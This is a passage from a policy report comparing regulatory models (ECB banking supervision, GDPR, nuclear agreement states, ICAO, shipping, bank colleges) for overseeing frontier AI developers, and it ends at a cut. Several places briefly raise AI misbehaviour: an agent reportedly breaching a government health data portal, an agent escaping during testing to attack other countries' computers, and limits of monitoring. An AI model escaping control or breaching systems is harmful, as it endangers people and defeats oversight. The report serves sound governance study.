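An evaluator can have excellent access and still leave the public poorly informed if the company controls the report. METR accepted terms that let OpenAI redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms of the work. The confidential version quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. The public version also omitted some details of how the main model had been trained and used.

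METR had some protection because it could state at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. It stated that OpenAI had not, except where the text noted otherwise. But OpenAI commented on the draft more generally, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR acknowledged that its wariness of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

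OpenAI had no duty to give anyone access, and with stricter terms there might have been no independent report. Its agents' reasoning could also reveal training methods to competitors. Critics of the terms still want a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes, to investigate AI incidents. An aircraft manufacturer can supply experts to the Board's investigation and submit its own view of the cause, but the Board decides the report's conclusions.

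METR's arrangement with OpenAI was reasonable for an evaluator whose access OpenAI could withdraw, but it would be a poor model for one acting on behalf of the state. Under section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would already have the full version when the developer published the redacted one, so a dispute over wording might delay publication but could not keep the finding from the government. The developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary on listed grounds, such as trade secrets or national security, and officials could challenge redactions that went too far.

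Embedded evaluators could get much of the same protection from a contract signed before they start work. The contract would let the company correct factual errors and request redactions on a short list of grounds, and an outside arbitrator allowed to read the full text would settle disagreements within a fixed time. Evaluators should also be free to announce that the company has reduced their access or ended the arrangement, because a company with something to hide could otherwise end it quietly.

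## Lead regulators within a union or federation

A delegating authority may prefer to give routine checks to another public body, because a public regulator has a legal right of access, while an embedded evaluator works under a contract that the developer can end. A union or federation usually has suitable bodies already, such as national authorities in the European Union or state agencies in the United States. The EU and the United States have both delegated in this way for years, in fields from banking to radioactive materials. Their systems differ mainly in how a firm gets its regulator, what that regulator must report to the central authority, and how the central authority can take the work back.

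### Small banks and the European Central Bank

During the euro crisis, many people concluded that national supervisors had been too gentle with their own countries' banks. In response, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (2013) made the European Central Bank (ECB) responsible for supervising the euro area's banks. The ECB supervises "significant" banks directly, through teams that include national staff, while national authorities supervise the others.

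Size mostly decides which banks are significant. A bank normally qualifies if it has more than €30 billion in assets, or if its assets are at least €5 billion and exceed 20% of its country's GDP. The ECB also supervises the three most significant banks in each country, banks that have sought direct aid from the euro-area rescue funds, and some banks with large cross-border business. A big bank therefore can't avoid ECB supervision by moving its headquarters from Frankfurt to Milan.

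The ECB's *Significance Assessment* (2025) lists 112 significant banks at the start of 2026. According to the ECB's annual report, there are also 1,828 less significant ones, counting each banking group once, and they hold about 15% of the sector's assets. The ECB therefore directly supervises only about 6% of the groups, but these hold most of the assets.

National authorities make supervisory decisions on smaller banks, but they must report regularly to the ECB and send it drafts of their most important decisions. The ECB can issue guidelines and general instructions for categories of banks, not for individual banks. In December 2025, for example, it issued a guideline on how national authorities should treat small banks' old bad loans. It can also send its own inspectors to a small bank, a power the EU's General Court upheld in *PNB Banka AS v European Central Bank* (2022).

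Under Article 6(5)(b) of the regulation, the ECB may "at any time" itself exercise all the relevant powers over a smaller bank if this is necessary to apply high supervisory standards consistently. It can do so at the national authority's request, or on its own initiative after consulting that authority. Under Article 69 of the ECB's framework regulation, in the text published by Better Regulation, the ECB can first require a report on the bank's supervisory history and risks.

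### How often the ECB has taken over

Nouy (2018), then chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, told a member of the European Parliament in a letter that the ECB had used the power once. She called it exceptional and wanted supervisors to try every alternative first. Her successor, Enria (2020), counted 11 take-overs by early 2020, out of more than 2,500 smaller banks.

Ten of the eleven cases were little more than administrative. Five banks were moving business into the euro area because of Brexit and would soon be large enough to count as significant. Three others could have gone back to national supervision but were about to qualify as significant again. Two were sister banks in a cross-border merger, and the ECB wanted one supervisor for the whole group. None of these cases involved a national authority that had defied the ECB, although the ECB may take such defiance into account.

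The eleventh bank was PNB Banka in Latvia, and this time the national supervisor asked the ECB to take over. *ECB will take over direct supervision of AS PNB Banka in Latvia* (*The Baltic Times*, 2019) linked the request to an international arbitration case that the bank had brought against the Latvian state. The case made it awkward for a Latvian authority to keep judging the bank. The ECB notified PNB Banka on March 4, 2019 and began supervising it directly a month later. By mid-August the ECB had concluded that the bank was failing or likely to fail, and it withdrew the bank's license the following February.

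It is unclear why take-overs are rare. National authorities may behave better because the ECB could step in, or the ECB may be reluctant to offend them. The record shows that a take-over can be useful even when no one has done anything wrong. A state AI regulator might likewise welcome one if a developer were suing it.

The power also extends only to tasks that the law has given the central authority. Nouy explained that the ECB could not use it to deal with money laundering, because its mandate covers the financial soundness of banks and leaves financial crime to national authorities. Similarly, a federal AI authority responsible only for catastrophic risk could not step in when a state neglected fraud.

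### Whose power the national authorities exercise

Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a development bank owned by a German state, did not want the ECB to supervise it. It had more than €30 billion in assets, which would normally put it under ECB supervision, but the regulation allows an exception in "particular circumstances". The bank argued that its business was low-risk and that the German authorities could supervise it at least as well.

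The bank lost in the General Court in 2017 and again on appeal to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2019). The judges held that a large bank could stay with its national authority only if that authority would achieve the regulation's aims better than the ECB, not just equally well.

The judgment's second and better-known holding is that the regulation makes the ECB "exclusively competent" for key supervisory tasks over all banks, with no exception for small ones. National authorities therefore assist the ECB. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2017), describing the earlier ruling, calls their work "a decentralised implementation of an exclusive competence of the ECB".

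Some lawyers, including Anzini (2019) in *What Role is left for National Authorities within the Single Supervisory Mechanism*, find the appeal ruling's reasoning unconvincing. Less than three months after that ruling, Germany's Constitutional Court read the same regulation as leaving national authorities with powers of their own.

The dispute makes little difference to an ordinary inspection in Stuttgart, but it would matter a good deal if a national authority resisted a take-over by the ECB. If the power belongs to the ECB, the ECB is only resuming its own work and need not prove that anyone failed, whereas taking over a power that belongs to the member states looks much more like a penalty.

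American AI legislation raises the same problem. Representative Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would keep stricter state laws in force alongside a federal minimum. A California official enforcing SB 53 would then be exercising California's power, so the federal government would have no delegated power to take back. If Congress wants to delegate oversight to a state regulator, it should write into the law that the regulator is carrying out a federal task.

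### The GDPR's lead authority

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, protects personal data across the EU but has no central supervisor like the European Central Bank. A company that handles data in several member states deals mainly with one lead supervisory authority, in the country of its main establishment. The main establishment is normally the company's central administration in the EU, but if another EU office decides why and how the company uses personal data, and has the power to carry out those decisions, that office counts instead.

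Companies can therefore choose their regulator by choosing where to put an office. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all run their European business from Ireland, whose low corporate tax attracted many technology companies long before the GDPR. As a result, Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads a large share of Europe's most important cases.

A lead authority is valuable to a company. When Italy's authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so any national authority could act against it independently. OpenAI later made an Irish subsidiary responsible for its European users' data.

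The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which normally have four weeks to object. If the lead rejects their objections, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the heads of the national authorities. The Board issues a binding decision, which the lead must follow in its final decision.

Meta's €1.2 billion fine resulted from this process. The Irish authority investigated Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States and proposed ordering a halt but no fine. Other authorities objected, and in April 2023 the Board told the Irish authority to impose one. The Irish authority announced the fine the next month, the largest under the GDPR at that time.

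The Board's intervention thus led to a record fine where Ireland had proposed none, but the Board could act only after Ireland had finished a draft, which took nearly two years. Other authorities can correct a weak draft, but they can do little about a late one, and they can't take over the case. The nearest equivalent is an urgent procedure that lets an authority impose measures in its own territory for up to three months and ask the Board to act. Norway did this in 2023 over Meta's targeted advertising, and the Board then instructed Ireland to impose a ban across the European Economic Area.

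### Ireland's pace and the new deadlines

On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian campaign group noyb filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram. The Irish authority issued its final decisions more than four and a half years later, at the end of 2022. In 2021, while these complaints were still pending, the European Parliament called on the Commission to take legal action against Ireland over its enforcement of the GDPR.

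The Irish Data Protection Commission can reasonably defend its record. Its fines since May 2018 total €4.04 billion, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, which is hard to call lenient. In 2025 it concluded 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority, 43% more than the year before, while new cases from individuals rose by 45% to 16,160. Its decisions also have to survive court challenges from companies with very large legal budgets. TikTok has appealed its €530 million fine and LinkedIn its €310 million one, according to Maples' *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*.

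The system also causes some of the delay. National authorities had different rules on matters such as which complaints to accept, and MediaLaws' *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases* gives this as one reason cases became slow and fragmented.

The Board adopted no binding decisions in 2024 or 2025, which it takes as a sign of growing consensus among the authorities, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. The Board may be right, but authorities might also object less often because disputes take so much work. Ireland also took the Board to court over an instruction to open new investigations into Meta, and lost in 2025.

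An EU regulation published in December 2025 sets deadlines for cross-border GDPR investigations. Digital Watch's *New EU rules aim to accelerate GDPR complaint handling* gives a limit of 15 months for a standard investigation, with up to 12 more for a particularly complex case, and 12 months for cases under a simplified procedure. The rules will apply to cross-border cases that begin after April 2, 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement*. They do not change the main-establishment rule, so the biggest cases will keep going to the same few authorities.

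Even the new pace would be too slow for frontier AI. A complex case could take 27 months, and a developer might replace its model several times before the authority decided whether the first one had been safe to release. A data protection case can still end in an order that applies to the company's future conduct, but an order about the safeguards on a model that nobody uses any more would be worth much less.

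### States that license nuclear materials

Since 1959, the US Atomic Energy Act has let the federal government transfer the licensing of many radioactive materials to a state by agreement, if the state's governor asks for it. The state must show that its program will protect public health and is compatible with the federal one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then gives up its authority over those materials in that state. About 40 states have such agreements.

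A company's regulator depends on where it uses the material, not where it has its head office. In an agreement state, a hospital that treats cancer with a radioactive source gets its license from the state, while a hospital in a neighboring state might get its license from the NRC. The NRC always keeps authority over nuclear power reactors, exports, and quantities of material large enough to start a chain reaction. The federal government has therefore delegated oversight of thousands of fairly small risks and kept oversight of the few that could cause a disaster.

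An agreement state must report serious events, such as the theft of a radioactive source, to the NRC. About every four years, a team reviews the state's program by reading license files, accompanying inspectors on visits, and checking whether the state has enough trained staff and is keeping up with inspections. The team usually includes reviewers from other agreement states, who know the work well but may be lenient because the colleagues they review could later review them.

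If a state's program performs badly, the NRC can monitor it more closely and then put it on probation, as it did with Georgia in 2013. The NRC can also suspend or end all or part of an agreement after giving the state notice and a chance for a hearing. In an emergency, it can temporarily suspend an agreement without a hearing if the state has failed to act. Idaho gave its program back voluntarily in 1991, but the NRC has not ended an agreement against a state's will.

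When an agreement begins, the NRC stops exercising its power and the state regulates under its own law. This is almost the reverse of what the European judges held in the Landeskreditbank case. To take the work back, the NRC must find that public health requires it or that the state has broken the Act's conditions. It therefore has to criticize the state publicly just when it needs the state's files and its staff's cooperation.

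### Taking back a workplace-safety program

Workplace safety shows how hard it is for the center to carry out such a threat. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lets a state run its own program if the program is at least as effective as OSHA's, and it may pay up to half the cost. More than 20 states run programs that cover private employers. After granting a program final approval, OSHA gives up most of its own enforcement in that state. It has never withdrawn a program over a state's objection.

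North Carolina came close to losing its workplace safety program after a 1991 fire at a chicken-processing plant in Hamlet killed 25 people, many of them trapped behind locked doors. State inspectors had never visited the plant in its 11 years of operation. OSHA could quickly resume some enforcement in the state because it had not yet given the program final approval, and it threatened to withdraw the program altogether. The state hired many more inspectors, strengthened its laws, and kept the program.

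Arizona's dispute with OSHA involved no such disaster. OSHA had complained for years that the state was slow to adopt federal standards, and in April 2022 it proposed to revoke its final approval. It did so partly because Arizona had not adopted an emergency rule protecting health workers from COVID-19, though OSHA itself had already withdrawn most of that rule. Arizona then adopted several of the missing standards, and OSHA dropped the proposal in February 2023.

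The federal government's threat produced improvements in both states, but it came after 25 deaths in North Carolina and years of complaints in Arizona. OSHA also knew that if it won, it would have to inspect a whole state's workplaces with staff it didn't have.

In 1987, California Governor George Deukmejian cut off funding for most of the state's workplace safety program, and OSHA had to step in until voters restored the program at the next year's election. A central regulator that can't do the work itself is in a weak position whether it wants to remove a state from its role or the state withdraws.

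The ECB avoids this difficulty because it can take over supervision of a single bank and leave the rest to the national authority. An AI law should likewise let the central regulator take over supervision of a single developer. This would require one new team, and the state regulator would keep its staff and some of its standing.

### The EU AI Act's central supervisor

Article 88 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise the providers of general-purpose AI models, which departs from the GDPR's arrangement. The Commission's AI Office does the work. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. If they need action on a general-purpose model, they can ask the Commission to use its powers, but they can't use those powers themselves.

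The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Ho-Dac (2024) explains in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* that the law presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission but may try to show that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. These rules apply regardless of where the company has its European office. Providers of such models that signed a July 2025 code of practice also write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office.

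The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, have applied since August 2, 2026. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the provider's documents don't settle whether it is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office an alert. The steps are roughly these:

1. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.
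2. The AI Office consults the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.
3. The Commission requests access to the model, through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and a deadline.
4. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.
5. The Commission decides what to do about the results and can require the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

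The fourth step delegates a small part of a centralized system's work to experts, who must have technical skill and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They test the model, but the Commission decides whether the provider has broken the law. The Commission also chooses and pays the experts, which avoids the main weakness of the American bills. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help assessing models for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control.

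The independence rule could be hard to apply. If the free computing credits that METR accepted from OpenAI disqualified it, the Commission might struggle to find enough good experts. The Commission would do better to supply computing power itself and judge past favors case by case.

Article 92 also provides for evaluations when there is a reason for one, but not for a visit every six months. The AI Office has well over 100 staff, but only some work on model safety. If the Commission was lenient with an American developer to calm a trade dispute with Washington, no national authority could open its own case, so there could be no equivalent of Norway's intervention against Meta.

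The EU has made a similar choice for another small group of powerful suppliers. Its law on the digital resilience of finance covers the technology companies that banks and insurers depend on, such as large cloud providers. According to PwC Legal, EU financial authorities have designated 19 of these companies as critical and assigned them Lead Overseers at EU level. The authorities had taken no enforcement action against them when PwC Legal wrote, so it is too early to call the system a success.

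### What would suit five to ten developers

Only five to ten companies in the West are likely to train the most capable models in the next few years. Most have their headquarters in California, and most of those with a European base have put it in Ireland. Borrowing each system's rule for assigning firms would give these results:

| Rule | In the United States | In the European Union |
|---|---|---|
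| Size, as in banking | A federal authority | The Commission |
| Main establishment, as under the GDPR | Mostly California | Mostly Ireland, with France for Mistral |
| Agreement with the center, as for nuclear materials | Any state that qualified, in practice mostly California | Any country that qualified, probably the same two |

The main-establishment rule looks the worst of these. It would make one state responsible for a danger to everyone, even though that state would depend on the companies for jobs and tax revenue. California might well remain strict, but a developer that disliked this could move its headquarters to Texas and get a new regulator. Ireland's regulator has at least had to answer to more than two dozen other authorities that vote on the Board. American states have no such board, and creating one would bring the delays seen under the GDPR.

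An agreement on the nuclear model would be better, because a federal authority would set the standard and check the state's work. But if California were the only state with real experience, reviewers from other states would be hard to find. The nuclear system is also designed for a different kind of risk, since states license hospitals and industrial users while the NRC regulates reactors, and a frontier developer has far more in common with a reactor.

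Banking fits best, although copying its rule would leave a central regulator few of the largest developers to delegate. National authorities are useful to the ECB because it could not easily supervise another 1,828 banking groups. Ten developers would be easier to supervise centrally. If each needed a permanent team of 15, the central regulator would need 150 people, which is a lot for CAISI today but a small federal agency by most standards. These teams could include state staff, as the ECB's include national staff. California's regulators would then keep their knowledge of the companies and would notice if federal regulators became too lenient.

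The usual objection is that this relies too much on Washington, where CAISI is weak and the president prefers self-policing. To address this, the June discussion draft would let state attorneys general opt in to receive all non-public information from audits and assessments, and to share enforcement power. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* explains that this way the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". This protection is sensible and would cost little, since the reports would already exist. It would work less well if the federal supervisor never commissioned a proper assessment, because the states would have nothing to read.

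Until the federal authority has enough staff, California is the obvious stand-in. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect its experience with SB 53 to provide useful evidence for federal policy. An agreement with a fixed end date could make California the lead regulator for developers based there, with full reports to the federal authority. The federal authority should be able to take over the oversight of any one developer within days, without proving that California had failed. The month's notice that the ECB gave PNB Banka would be too long if a model were already misbehaving.

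Delegation makes more sense for smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act already distinguishes "very large" developers from "large" ones, so the federal authority could supervise the first group itself and leave the second to the states. The ECB's experience suggests that the take-over power would be most useful for developers near the boundary between the two groups. The ECB has mainly used the power for banks that were about to grow too large for national supervision, and AI companies can grow much faster than banks. A broad enough take-over power could also let the federal authority supervise, before it releases anything, a research venture that falls outside the bill's definitions because it has no revenue.

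## An international body relying on national regulators

No international body can currently order an AI developer to do anything. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a mostly Chinese group, lists the organizations that come closest to having such power. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and has held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Government institutes from several countries test models together. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. These bodies share knowledge and discuss rules. International delegation to national regulators has therefore only been proposed for AI, though it already exists in older industries such as aviation, shipping and banking.

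Countries without frontier developers have the most to gain from an international body. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australian officials have no authority over how OpenAI tests its models in California, so they depend on the quality of American oversight. An international body could check that oversight on behalf of every country exposed to the risk.

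An international body would be in a weaker position than the European Central Bank because it would have only the powers its members agreed to, and the most important members could leave.

### Certifying states instead of companies

The fullest proposal for relying on national regulators comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An International AI Organization would certify countries, which would go on regulating their own companies. It would work roughly as follows:

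1. The organization writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law. In one version, it would license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train large models, and data centers with more than about 1,000 specialized chips.
3. The organization audits the country, checking both its laws and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them.
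4. If the country passes, the organization certifies it.
5. Certified countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

A developer would not normally meet an international inspector. But a country too small or poor to run its own AI regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies. The country would still impose any penalties itself.

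Trager and colleagues also suggest certifying only states that adopt the trade restrictions. International sanctions often fail because each state waits for another to act first, but certified states would already have these restrictions in law, so avoiding enforcement would take political effort. They concede that this stronger version would be harder to launch, and that if one or two large markets left, others might follow.

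The import ban is the least convincing part of the proposal. A carmaker may use AI to design a component or write some of its software, and a customs officer can't tell which model was used. Applied literally, the ban could cover most manufactured goods. Restricting access to the uncertified country's models would be more practical, although software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods.

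Some evidence suggests that the general method works. Trager and colleagues cite research that found treaties with trade provisions much more likely to achieve their aims. They also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. The rise shows that countries will change their laws to stay off the list, but it isn't evidence that criminals launder less money, and Trager and colleagues accept that this effect is hard to assess.

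### An agency that inspects companies

Other proposals start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and their data centers. The paper also covers national regulation, an agreement on chips, and an American-led partnership of governments and companies to train frontier models.

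National regulators would still do much of the work, and Belfield sees the difference from Trager's design as one of degree. The agency would grow in five phases. First, national institutes would test new models. Second, they would share data and methods through a network. Third, governments would agree on common safeguards at AI summits. Fourth, the agency would begin to monitor compliance, initially by comparing what companies publish with independent auditors' findings. For instance, if a safety framework promised a certain level of security for a dangerous model, the agency would check whether the developer had provided it. The fifth phase would be trial audits of data centers.

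The agency would get its leverage from an agreement among members not to sell large numbers of advanced chips to a country unless the agency had found it compliant, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports. Chips go out of date quickly, so a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the agency for long. Supply is also concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in chipmaking depend on one to three companies, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the controlled nuclear goods.

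Training a frontier model takes huge, power-hungry data centers, which are easy to find. Belfield makes this point in reply to critics of the nuclear comparison, who say that software is too intangible to inspect. But a developer can also make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or more computation when it answers, so an agency that watched only training runs would miss part of the risk. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the main legal thresholds do not cover the computation a model uses when it answers.

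A deeper problem with the nuclear precedent is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty uses inspections to check countries without nuclear weapons, while the established nuclear powers accept far less inspection. An AI agency would most need to inspect the leaders in AI. The IAEA was also slow to develop its methods. It began work in 1957, but its members didn't settle on a standard inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

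### Aviation audits and transferred duties

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, is the closest working model for certifying states. Since 1999 it has audited national aviation authorities. Its auditors check, for example, whether an authority has enough qualified inspectors and whether it examines an airline properly before licensing it. ICAO publishes a score for each country, and also a "significant safety concern" if it finds that the country can't properly oversee its airlines. It can't ground a plane, so the consequences depend on other governments.

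Thailand faced those consequences after ICAO's auditors found in early 2015 that Thai officials had licensed airlines without adequate checks. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and ICAO published its concern in June. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and re-examined the airlines that flew abroad. ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether foreign authorities meet ICAO's standards. It downgraded Thailand in December 2015, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States, and restored the rating only in 2025, more than seven years after ICAO had cleared the country. International certification thus didn't oblige the FAA to trust Thailand. Trager and colleagues would allow similar national checks for AI, but they recognize that a certificate is less useful if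 importing countries repeat the assessment.

ICAO can also help a country that fails an audit. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train its staff. An AI body would find it harder to provide such help, because there are few specialists and most of them work in a handful of countries.

Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind ICAO, the country where a plane is registered is responsible for its safety, even if an airline leases the plane and flies it on the other side of the world. Article 83 bis, in force since 1997, lets that country transfer some or all of its main safety duties to the country where the airline is based. Once the two countries have registered the agreement with ICAO, or notified other members directly, the members bound by the article must accept the transfer, so each duty has one responsible authority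 and other countries know which it is.

Bermuda used the article for planes leased to Russian airlines. Russia took over supervising flight operations and crews, while Bermuda remained responsible for airworthiness. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions prevented Bermuda from checking the planes properly, so it suspended their airworthiness certificates. Russia put hundreds of foreign-owned planes on its own register and kept flying them, mainly on domestic routes. ICAO published a significant safety concern about Russia in June 2022, but this did not get the planes returned.

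The article could still be a useful template for AI among friendly states. If a developer trains a model in one country and runs it for customers from data centers in another, the first country could transfer responsibility for monitoring the model's use to the second. The first country should keep the power to reassess the model, since reassessment and monitoring need different evidence. The Bermudan case also suggests that the first country should settle in advance how it can stop the model from running if relations break down.

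### Ship surveys and classification societies

In shipping, national authorities delegate further, to private organizations. International law requires the state whose flag a ship flies to make sure that the ship is safe. Many flag states lack surveyors around the world, so they authorize classification societies, which are specialist organizations such as Lloyd's Register, to inspect ships and issue certificates on their behalf. The shipowner chooses and pays the society. Shipowners can also choose the flag, so a careless owner can look for both a lenient state and a lenient society.

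In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. It flew Malta's flag, and the Italian classification society RINA had certified it. Three years later the *Prestige*, a Bahamian-flagged tanker certified by the American Bureau of Shipping, sank off Spain and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes. France and Spain had to clean up oil from ships that other states had approved through private surveyors.

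The EU responded to the *Erika* by taking more control over the societies. A society already needed EU recognition before a member state could authorize it to survey ships under that state's flag. The EU then moved decisions on recognition from national governments to the European Commission and set up the European Maritime Safety Agency, which inspects the societies. A 2009 regulation requires the Commission to assess each society at least every two years. The Commission can fine a society up to 5% of its average annual turnover or withdraw its recognition.

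Neither RINA nor the American Bureau of Shipping lost its EU recognition over the disasters. Withdrawing recognition from either one would have forced the owners of every EU-flagged ship it surveyed, including sound ships, to find another society. Fines let the Commission penalize a society with less disruption.

From October 2003, the EU also barred single-hulled tankers from carrying heavy fuel oil to or from its ports, whatever their flag or certificate. Port inspectors can board a foreign ship and detain it if it is unsafe. A country buying AI services could likewise accept a foreign audit as a starting point but run its own tests and refuse a model that failed. The comparison is limited because port inspectors can examine the whole ship, while a tester with a customer account sees only the model's answers.

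### Home and host bank supervisors

A bank that works across borders has a home supervisor in the country where its parent company is based, and host supervisors wherever else it does business. Since 1975, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, has issued principles for dividing the work between them. The home supervisor oversees the whole group, and the hosts oversee its local operations.

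The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) exposed the weakness of this arrangement. It was legally based in Luxembourg, had its main offices in London, and operated in about 70 countries, and no supervisor had a full view of it. In the late 1980s, several supervisors formed a college, a group that meets to share information about one bank, but they did not close BCCI until July 1991, after years of enormous fraud.

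The Basel Committee then set minimum standards under which a host could restrict or refuse a bank if its home supervisor did not oversee the whole group properly. Congress passed a similar rule in 1991, which generally requires the Federal Reserve to be satisfied with a foreign bank's home supervision before letting it open an American branch. This is a form of jurisdictional certification, except that the host makes the judgment itself, one bank at a time.

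Host countries can still suffer from a home supervisor's mistakes. When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki failed in 2008, more than 300,000 British savers had money in its online branch, Icesave. Iceland was responsible for supervising the bank's solvency, and European rules gave Britain little say. Britain repaid the savers itself and used an anti-terrorism law to freeze the bank's assets.

In November 2008, the G20 governments called for a college of supervisors for every major cross-border bank. The bank's home supervisor chairs the meetings, where members compare their assessments and plan joint work, but outside the EU a college generally can't overrule the home supervisor. Some host countries wanted stronger protection. Since 2016, the United States has required the largest foreign banks to hold their American subsidiaries through a local company that has its own capital and is supervised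 by the Federal Reserve.

Supervisory colleges would suit frontier AI better than they suit banking in one respect, because there would be perhaps ten of them, one for each developer. They would not need a new treaty. But a bank's local subsidiary can hold money to repay local savers, and no equivalent reserve would protect a host country from a dangerous model run abroad.

### When one regulator doubts another

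Suppose a developer has its headquarters in state A and sells its model in state B. A's regulator reports that the developer's filter blocks 97% of dangerous biological requests. B's testers use ordinary customer accounts and get 15% of such requests through. A's regulator replies that B's requests were unrealistic but refuses to show B its own because they would help an attacker.

| Model | What B can do | Main cost |
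|---|---|---|
| No international arrangement | Restrict or ban the model | B's businesses lose it, and A may retaliate |
| Jurisdictional certification | Ask for a new audit of A's regulator | Months of delay, and a verdict on all of A over one model |
| International agency | Ask for an inspection of the developer | A must admit inspectors, and B may see only their conclusion |
| Article 83 bis | Agree with A to monitor the model's use in B | B needs staff and becomes responsible for any failure |
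| Shipping | Recognize only certain auditors, and test the model before allowing sales | B pays for testing that can't reach the developer's internal records |
| Banking college | Question A's regulator, see parts of its file and propose a joint test | A keeps the final decision and must trust B with secrets |

B should take the dispute to the college first, because the two regulators could check the disputed fact together. B could give its test questions to A's staff, who would run them on the model in a secure room with one of B's testers present. That might take a week. If A refused, B could require the developer to block biological questions from users in B until the matter was settled, which would harm B much less than losing the whole model.

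An audit of A's entire system would make sense only if B found similar errors at several developers. It is a poor way to settle a dispute about one filter, because A would fight hard to protect its certificate and the auditors might never look at the filter.

B's bargaining power depends on its size. A developer might leave a small market but would probably negotiate with the EU or Japan. Small countries could join a regional college and agree to restrict a model together.

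A more serious weakness of all the options based on market access is that an AI agent that escapes during testing in A can attack computers in B even if nobody in B has bought the model. An unsafe airline's planes, by contrast, can't crash in B if B keeps them out of its airspace. To reduce the risk from escaped agents, B needs A to supervise the developer's internal use and to warn B quickly when something goes wrong.

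### Ignoring a withdrawn certificate

The leading AI states might not care if an international body withdrew their certification. Most frontier developers are American, as are the designers of the most advanced AI chips. If the body decertified the United States, its other members would have to give up American models, and they could hardly threaten to withhold chips from it. In 2022 even Russia, a less dominant state, kept flying planes after losing international approval.

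Defenders can reply that leading developers want foreign customers and would press their government to stay certified, as airlines do. Trager and colleagues also suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This would give those countries a reason to join, but also more influence over any decision to withdraw their own certificates.

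Withdrawal is therefore a credible threat mainly against countries with middle-sized AI industries that need foreign chips and markets. A narrower sanction is more likely to work against the United States or China. Members could stop accepting national approvals for one developer, or for one kind of risk, without giving up everything that country's companies sell.

### Keeping secrets and dealing with rivals

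Trager's proposal limits the risk to developers' secrets by leaving company inspections to the home state, so the international body sees the regulator's work but not the model. This only partly solves the problem, because the body can't judge a difficult assessment without some technical detail. Even setting a standard may require secret knowledge. If a new algorithm made training ten times more efficient, a limit on computation would need revising, but explaining the change would alert rivals to the advance.

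Trager and colleagues borrow several safeguards from the IAEA, which receives intelligence from national governments. The IAEA restricts this intelligence to a few staff, makes them sign confidentiality agreements and punishes breaches. States can also brief its director privately. For AI, a state could recommend a standard without explaining its technical basis, though other states would then have less reason to accept it. These methods are good enough for many tests of finished models, but they would not persuade the US government to share its developers' best training methods with an organization that employed Chinese officials.

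Distrust between rivals is harder to overcome, because each side may suspect the other's regulator of hiding problems to help its own country's companies. Technical monitoring could in theory reduce the need for trust, but Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system and wants to cheat.

The practical reply is to start with an agency of allies. Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely, given the general hostility, China's objection to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. Allies would share more and could start sooner. But if China ignored their rules, the allies might be at a disadvantage, and China would have little reason to respect a standard it didn't help write. An agency of allies is still worth having for disputes like the one between A and B, but it doesn't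 address the competition that makes developers hurry.

### Washington, Beijing and mutual recognition

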